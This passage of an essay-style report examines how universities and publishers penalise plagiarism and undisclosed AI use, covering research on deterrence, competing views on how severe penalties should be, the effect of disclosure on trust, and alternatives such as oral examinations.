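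Very little of this evidence is about plagiarism specifically. Memon and colleagues found that authors were more likely to leave around the time of a retraction for plagiarism or other misconduct than one for a mistake, but the comparison did not adjust for other differences. Redman and Merz found that plagiarists were more likely to keep publishing than people who had invented or manipulated data. Redman attributed this to plagiarists receiving lighter penalties. In the same data, fabrication and falsification were 8.8 times as likely as other offences to lead to a funding exclusion. Wayne State University quotes her as saying that plagiarism also does less harm to science. The sample is too small to tell which reason explains the difference.

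None of these studies can properly separate the effect of a penalty from that of publicity. The ORI names the people it sanctions, so they lose their grants and their reputation at about the same time. Memon and colleagues came closest by measuring the online attention each retraction received. The gap between retracted authors and their matches widened as attention increased. But shocking cases attract more attention and may also bring heavier penalties that the data don't include. About 64% of the retracted papers received no online attention, so retractions without publicity also deserve study.

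Denmark could provide a better test because its national board publishes misconduct decisions without names. A researcher could compare the people whom newspapers identified, such as Hans Bonde, with those who stayed anonymous. But the board finds misconduct so rarely that collecting enough cases would take decades.

### Coming back

In 2005, Kodansha withdrew the manga artist Yuki Suetsugu's current series and all her books in print after she admitted tracing. Two years later, it began to run her new series, *Chihayafuru*, for which she is now far better known than for the tracing. The series won the Manga Taishō, a prize chosen largely by booksellers, in 2009 and the Kodansha Manga Award in 2011. It ran until 2022, filled 50 volumes and became a television series and three films.

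Suetsugu had admitted what she did, and her publisher was willing to try again. Readers could also check whether she had changed by looking for the pictures that any suspicious new pages were copied from. They cannot check a novelist who returns after an AI scandal in the same way, because AI-generated text has no original to look for. Her second book could attract the same suspicion even if she wrote all of it herself.

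Two German politicians who lost their doctorates later gained new posts or qualifications. Annette Schavan became ambassador to the Holy See in 2014, the year after she lost her doctorate. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg later earned a new doctorate at the University of Southampton, although he has not held ministerial office again.

Jayson Blair's newspaper career ended for good when he resigned from *The New York Times* in May 2003, after copying from other newspapers and inventing scenes and quotations. The paper found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since the previous October, and described them in a long front-page report. He published a memoir the following year and later worked as a life coach. An editor who hired him would have had to trust his account of interviews the editor had not seen, whereas Suetsugu's publisher could see all of her work on the page.

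Few institutions offer a formal way back. First offenders can avoid IEEE's publishing ban and the list if they complete a course on plagiarism within 30 days, but repeat offenders do not get this option. An older, undated page from the IEEE Signal Processing Society listed a 90-day deadline and a minimum exam score of 70. According to that page, IEEE introduced the course because it was banning more authors for plagiarism every year. The course makes sense for someone who never learned to cite properly, but it is less obvious what the course would teach an author who copied most of an article and put her own name on it.

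### Whether penalties deter

Researchers cannot easily tell whether penalties prevent passing off, because people who decide against it leave no trace. Surveys ask people what they have done and what they think would happen if someone found out. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* surveyed 6,200 trainee doctors in southwest China. Of those who expected minor consequences, 93% reported some misconduct, compared with 30% of those who expected serious ones. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were about 20 times as high in the first group.

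Fear of punishment may explain part of that gap, but a trainee who has already broken the rules and got away with it will naturally expect milder consequences. Correlations in the same survey can be misleading. Trainees who had attended a course on research integrity had about four times the odds of misconduct, but the courses are unlikely to have caused it. Attendees may have done more research or learned to recognise their own misconduct.

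Experiments with students give better evidence. Braumoeller and Gaines (2001) found that stern warnings had almost no effect on plagiarism in a political science class, but telling students that software would check their essays reduced it sharply. The penalty was the same, so the greater risk of getting caught probably made the difference. Dee and Jacob (2012) randomly assigned some American college classes to take a short online tutorial on plagiarism, which also reduced copying. A follow-up survey suggested that the tutorial worked by teaching students what plagiarism was rather than by making them more afraid of detection.

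Research on crime is mostly consistent with the software experiment. The US National Institute of Justice concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. A laboratory experiment by Friesen (2012) gives reason for caution. It kept the expected penalty constant, just as a 10% risk of a two-year ban and a 20% risk of a one-year ban both average 0.2 years. Participants broke the rules less often when the penalty was heavier than when detection was more likely. But they knew the exact odds of being caught, while an author tempted to submit a chatbot's chapter can only guess them.

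If certainty does matter more, undisclosed AI use will be much harder to deter than copying. Plagiarism software can show a student the sentences she copied, so the threat in Braumoeller and Gaines's experiment was believable. Nearly all the AI-generated work in the University of Reading's test went undetected, and students who get away with it once have good reason to expect the same next time. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a better detector or a harsher penalty would deter them more.

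## How severe the penalty should be

A penalty that deters people can still be too harsh for what they did. Scholars and institutions disagree about how serious undisclosed AI use is. Some want to punish it like ghostwriting, while others want lighter penalties because it takes nothing from another author and the rules are still unsettled. A third group would punish unchecked errors and false declarations, but not the AI use itself.

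### Punish it like ghostwriting

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, the journal *Science* told authors that text written by the chatbot was not original because it was "plagiarized from ChatGPT". It said it would treat a breach as misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism". Later that year, *Science* relaxed the rule and began to accept disclosed use. In ITEdgeNews' *Draft law sets out penalties for AI-aided academic writing*, Liu Dong, who teaches journalism at Renmin University of China, similarly says that for students, having AI ghostwrite an essay is "the same" as plagiarising somebody else's thesis.

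The reasoning is that a false credential misleads people equally, whoever did the work. An employer who hires a graduate to write reports is no better off if her thesis came from a chatbot instead of a friend. Interviewed in *When AI writes the thesis, what does a degree prove?* (Lee, 2026), Lars Strannegard, president of the Stockholm School of Economics, compared outsourcing academic work to AI to "going to the gym and bringing a forklift". He was talking about education, not penalties, but the comparison explains why some people see no difference between the two kinds of help, since the student doesn't build the skill in either case.

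For research, the biochemist Bor Luen Tang of the National University of Singapore goes further, writing in *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* that undeclared use "deserves no second chance", particularly if the author has not verified the content. Tang classifies it as falsification, which under the American definition includes manipulating research processes so that the record misrepresents the research. An author who hides a model's part in a paper misrepresents where the contents came from, and one who hasn't checked them also misrepresents how reliable they are. Tang wants journals to inform the author's university and threaten retraction instead of letting authors add a declaration afterwards.

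Tang admits that this may sound "extreme or even far-fetched", and for some uses it does. An author who used AI only to polish her language would have to supply her prompts and original draft, and an imprecise declaration would also count as misrepresentation. But using a chatbot to correct punctuation doesn't make an astronomer's report of her telescope readings less accurate. The argument is much stronger for a paper that nobody checked.

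*Redefining plagiarism in the age of AI*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, offers the simpler principle of treating AI-generated content "as though it came from a human". Submitting a chapter written by a chatbot would then be as serious as submitting one written by a friend, while having a chatbot proofread your work would be as harmless as having a friend do it.

### Punish it lightly

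*Why treating generative AI as plagiarism is not accepted by students*, published by Academica, summarises an article by Clay Shirky of New York University. Shirky points out that ordinary plagiarism wrongs two people, because the student deceives the teacher and takes from the writer. He explains that students commonly regard copying text from a chatbot as a "victimless crime" because it often has no single source. He concludes that universities need to rethink their policies.

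In *Aspirational Attribution*, the American law professor Brian Frye questions the reasons for punishing even ordinary plagiarism, which he calls "the only capital scholarly offense". He complains that almost everyone wants to punish it, but "no one bothers to explain why".

Others blame the assignment. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, quotes Dawson and colleagues, who say the challenge is "not one of student morality but one of assessment design". On this view, a university that sets a take-home task that a chatbot can do shares the responsibility for what happens. Ansari examined 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and found that only four prohibit AI by default. Of the 23 that take a position on detectors, 16 reject them. The University of Florida opinion piece *Is student use of generative AI cheating?* (2025) calls bans and detection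 software "reactionary". Writers on this side say more about rules and policing than about how heavy a penalty should be.

The best argument against severe penalties is that the rules are uneven. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied 15 hypothetical cases to the published rules of 20 Australian universities, and in 56 of the 300 combinations the rules supported no clear answer. A student who has a model rewrite her prose, and says so, would be within the rules on certain conditions at five universities, clearly in breach at five and possibly in breach at eight, with no clear answer at the other two. A severe penalty is hard to justify for something another university allows. But all 20 universities clearly prohibited using AI when the assignment itself banned it, so a student who ignores such a ban can't blame confusing rules.

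The argument that everybody does it is weaker. According to the Austrian university IT:U, a May 2026 study in *Science* surveyed 95,513 students at 20 American research universities. About two-thirds had used generative AI in 2023/24, but the researchers estimated that only 9% had cheated with it. Those figures are now old, but they show that AI use can be common without cheating being common.

Passing off AI-generated work probably also harms some authors. Lemley and Ouellette, in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, write that generative AI "does get its ideas from somewhere" and is "quite bad at identifying the source", so somebody may lose credit without ever finding out. They still want universities and scholarly norms, rather than the law, to deal with this. Students also compete with each other for prizes, places and jobs, so a classmate who wrote her own essay can lose out even if no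 author does.

### Punish errors and false declarations

Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik come close to the third view in a commentary that Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes. Hosseini calls it "fine and in fact helpful" to use AI to make writing more readable and to bounce ideas back and forth, as long as the user checks the output. They want definitions of research misconduct to state that a person can commit it when using an AI tool, so that a researcher who reuses someone's idea cannot blame the chatbot. They still care about AI use itself, since they want researchers to disclose it when it is substantial. arXiv's one-year ban fits the third view more closely because it targets only unchecked output.

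Seoul National University's January 2026 guidelines allow AI in principle and make users responsible for the output, but lecturers can still prohibit it in their own courses, and students who ignore a ban face penalties (The Korea Times, 2026).

This approach has a large practical advantage because invented references are much easier to prove than AI use. There is also a philosophical argument for it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes the view of Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who write with AI deserve blame when it goes wrong but not matching praise when it goes well.

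A mark is a form of praise, so a student who hands in a flawless chapter written by a chatbot receives credit she has not earned. A rule against errors doesn't cover her, so the university can penalise her only if it asked what she used and she lied.

### Where the analogies fail

People who want severe penalties often compare chatbots to essay mills, companies that write students' essays for money. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* concludes that several laws against essay mills are broad enough to cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if its provider did not know what the student was doing. But the English law of 2022 punishes people who sell or advertise essays, and BERA's blog notes that buying one is still legal. These laws therefore offer little guidance on what penalty a student deserves.

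An essay mill's customer also has to find a seller, pay and wait, which shows planning. Some mills later blackmail their customers by threatening to report them, and RNZ's *ChatGPT could have an upside for universities* argues that free chatbots could keep students safer by putting the mills out of business. A chatbot, by contrast, gives permitted and forbidden help in the same conversation, so a student can start by asking for a reading list and end up with three paragraphs. Using a chatbot is most like using an essay mill when a student types in the essay question and submits the answer. Payment need not matter in that case, and Austria's law against academic ghostwriting also covers unpaid work.

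A paid ghostwriter agrees to go unnamed, can refuse to write something she knows is false, and can later tell an investigator who wrote what. A chatbot offers much less protection on all these points. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reports that writers are far less likely to disclose or credit AI than human collaborators, and *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study in which participants were more willing to credit human ghostwriters than AI. Some people who don't mention a chatbot may not think of it as a contributor. This is a reason to be careful about inferring intent to deceive, even though the examiner is just as wrong about who wrote the work.

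Defenders of AI art cite the precedent of studio assistants. Rubens ran a large workshop, and Damien Hirst has said openly that assistants painted nearly all of his spot paintings. When Rubens offered pictures to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton in 1618, he listed which he had painted himself and which his pupils had painted and he had retouched. The precedent supports an illustrator who directs a model closely and tells the buyer, but not one who hides the model or who leaves nearly every decision to it by writing a single-line prompt. It helps students even less because, unlike Hirst, they submit work so that their own ability can be assessed.

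Editing software is the comparison most favorable to AI users, since no university expels anyone for using a spelling checker. But a spelling checker corrects a sentence the student has already written, while a model can also supply the argument. Tang draws a similar line between using AI to extend one's own thinking and handing the thinking over. Many of the Australian rules instead depend on whether machine-written text remains in the final work, so they can apply to a student whose ideas are entirely her own. Poudyal got exactly the same spread of results for a model that rewrote a student's language as for one that drafted a whole paragraph, both with disclosure and without.

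### Whether disclosure costs trust

People have less reason to be honest about using AI if honesty makes readers think worse of them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on qualities including beauty and meaning when the paintings were labelled as AI-made.

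*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that when AI authorship is disclosed, trust falls less among people who like AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that in one study of news writing, listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) found the opposite for research abstracts. Disclosure raised ratings of trust and quality for every type of abstract in the experiment, perhaps because scientists increasingly regard it as good professional practice. Participants who were unsure who had written an abstract looked for robotic phrases instead of judging the science. A scientist may therefore have less to fear from disclosure than a novelist. None of these experiments seems to have tested examiners marking student work, the evidence a university would most need.

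The prospect of losing even a few marks can give a student reason to hide AI use. Suppose she expects to lose three marks if she declares it, and puts the chance of being caught if she doesn't at 6%, the share of AI-generated work that markers caught in the University of Reading's test. If she cares only about marks, she will hide it unless she expects a penalty of more than 50 marks (3 ÷ 0.06). If declaring it lost her no marks, a much smaller penalty would be enough. Universities might therefore gain more by making sure that examiners don't mark students down for AI use that is permitted and declared than by raising penalties. Ansari notes that the limited evidence suggests many students do not complete the declarations their universities require.

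Some people lose nothing by disclosing AI's role in their work. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the Spanish-language blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, describes a five-page mathematics paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026, signed by its model Claude. The paper constructs a counterexample that settles the problem for Hilbert spaces, a case that had been open for decades. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

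COPE's guidance would not let a journal list Claude as an author, but nobody passed anything off here, and readers can rely on the proof checkers instead of an author's word. None of the three views gives a reason to punish anyone. The case is weak evidence on whether other people would benefit from honesty, since Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from crediting it. Frye's *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo* (2025), in which he states that he produced the text with ChatGPT, is also weak evidence, because a law professor with a named chair risks much less than a student.

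### One thesis in four versions

A hypothetical master's student writes a thesis on the herring trade in Bergen. Her university asks her to declare any use of AI, and she ticks "none". The writers above do not discuss her case, so the penalties in this table are inferences from their arguments.

| What the model did | Punish it like ghostwriting | Punish it lightly | Punish errors and false declarations |
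|---|---|---|---|
| Polished her language | A warning at most, as for an undeclared proofreader | Advice | A warning for the false declaration |
| Drafted an accurate literature review | A failed thesis, as for a bought chapter | A lower mark, or a new chapter | A penalty for the false declaration only |
| Invented the bibliography | A failed thesis and a finding of misconduct | A failed thesis, with a chance to resubmit | A failed thesis and a finding of misconduct |
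| Wrote the whole text | Expulsion, or revocation if she has graduated | A failed thesis, then a new one under supervision | A failed thesis and a heavy penalty for the false declaration |

The three views largely agree about the polished language, although Tang would be far stricter. They also agree that the thesis with the invented bibliography should fail and that nobody should get a degree for a thesis a model wrote. They disagree about whether she should get another chance after submitting the last version.

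The written rules are less clear than this agreement suggests. Of Poudyal's 20 universities, only 11 clearly prohibited invented references, and 11 clearly prohibited using a model to write a major draft without disclosing it. Most of the others had rules that might apply. A second coder agreed with only 57% of the classifications they checked, so small differences between these counts mean little.

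The main disagreement is over the literature review. Everything in it is true, and a historian of the herring trade could rely on it. At Oxford, if it made up a quarter of the thesis, the usual starting point would be a mark of zero. Under a rule that punishes only errors and false declarations, the student would face no penalty if the university had forgotten to ask about AI. Having no penalty seems too lenient if the examiners were marking her ability to survey the literature, because the chapter is no evidence of it. Expulsion seems too harsh, since the archival research and the argument are her own. If the university gave her no credit for the chapter and made her write a new one, she would have to demonstrate that ability herself. It could impose a separate, smaller penalty for the lie.

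### Alternatives to punishment

A university can sometimes deal with suspect work without deciding who cheated. The Korea Times (2025) reported in December that a teaching assistant at Seoul National University had found that nearly half the students in an online exam had opened other windows. The logs did not show what was in those windows. The professor cancelled the results and set new coursework instead of disciplining anyone. This avoided the risk of a false finding of misconduct, but honest students had to do the work twice and any who had cheated lost only time.

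Oral examination works best if everyone has to take it, because then nobody is singled out as a suspect. In Ansari's sample, 21 of 55 documents mention oral checks or checks on the writing process. HEPI's *Verifiable judgment* (2026) recommends oral exams and supervised problem-solving, and calls for Britain's quality agency to require a minimum share of assessment that students cannot delegate. Oral exams take a lot of staff time. Two examiners who spend 20 minutes with each of 200 students need about 133 hours between them. Written exams take less, and Hendrick's *The Death of the University Degree* (2026) reports that Glasgow has announced a return to holding them in person.

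The Learning Agency's *Before Students Use AI, They Should Prove They Don’t Need It* proposes a "Human Intelligence Certificate" that students would earn before starting a degree. It would show that they could once work without AI, but not what they learned afterwards.

Alan Finkel, formerly Australia's chief scientist, wants to certify the degree itself. In *Universities should be audited for whether learning outcomes are met* (2026), he argues that supervised assessment is expensive and that employers can't tell which universities pay for it. He proposes that independent auditors award a mark to universities where every student passes a supervised test of each required skill. Other assignments could openly encourage students to use AI. In October his company, Proudly Human, unveiled a mark for "personally earned" degrees, according to Times Higher Education's *New 'trust mark' promises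 to certify 'personally earned' degrees* (2026). The company already certifies books, including a collection of Pope Leo XIV's writing on AI ethics, according to its newsletter.

Finkel has a commercial interest in the idea, and readers who commented on his article were mostly unimpressed. One doubted that the whole world could agree on standards when a single department could not, and said that a university is no more responsible for its students' learning than a gym is for its members' fitness. Another replied that gyms do not award qualifications that employers rely on, which seems right as long as employers do rely on degrees. If the scheme worked, take-home essays written by chatbots would matter much less, because they could not earn anyone a degree. Universities would still need penalties for students who smuggle phones into the supervised test.
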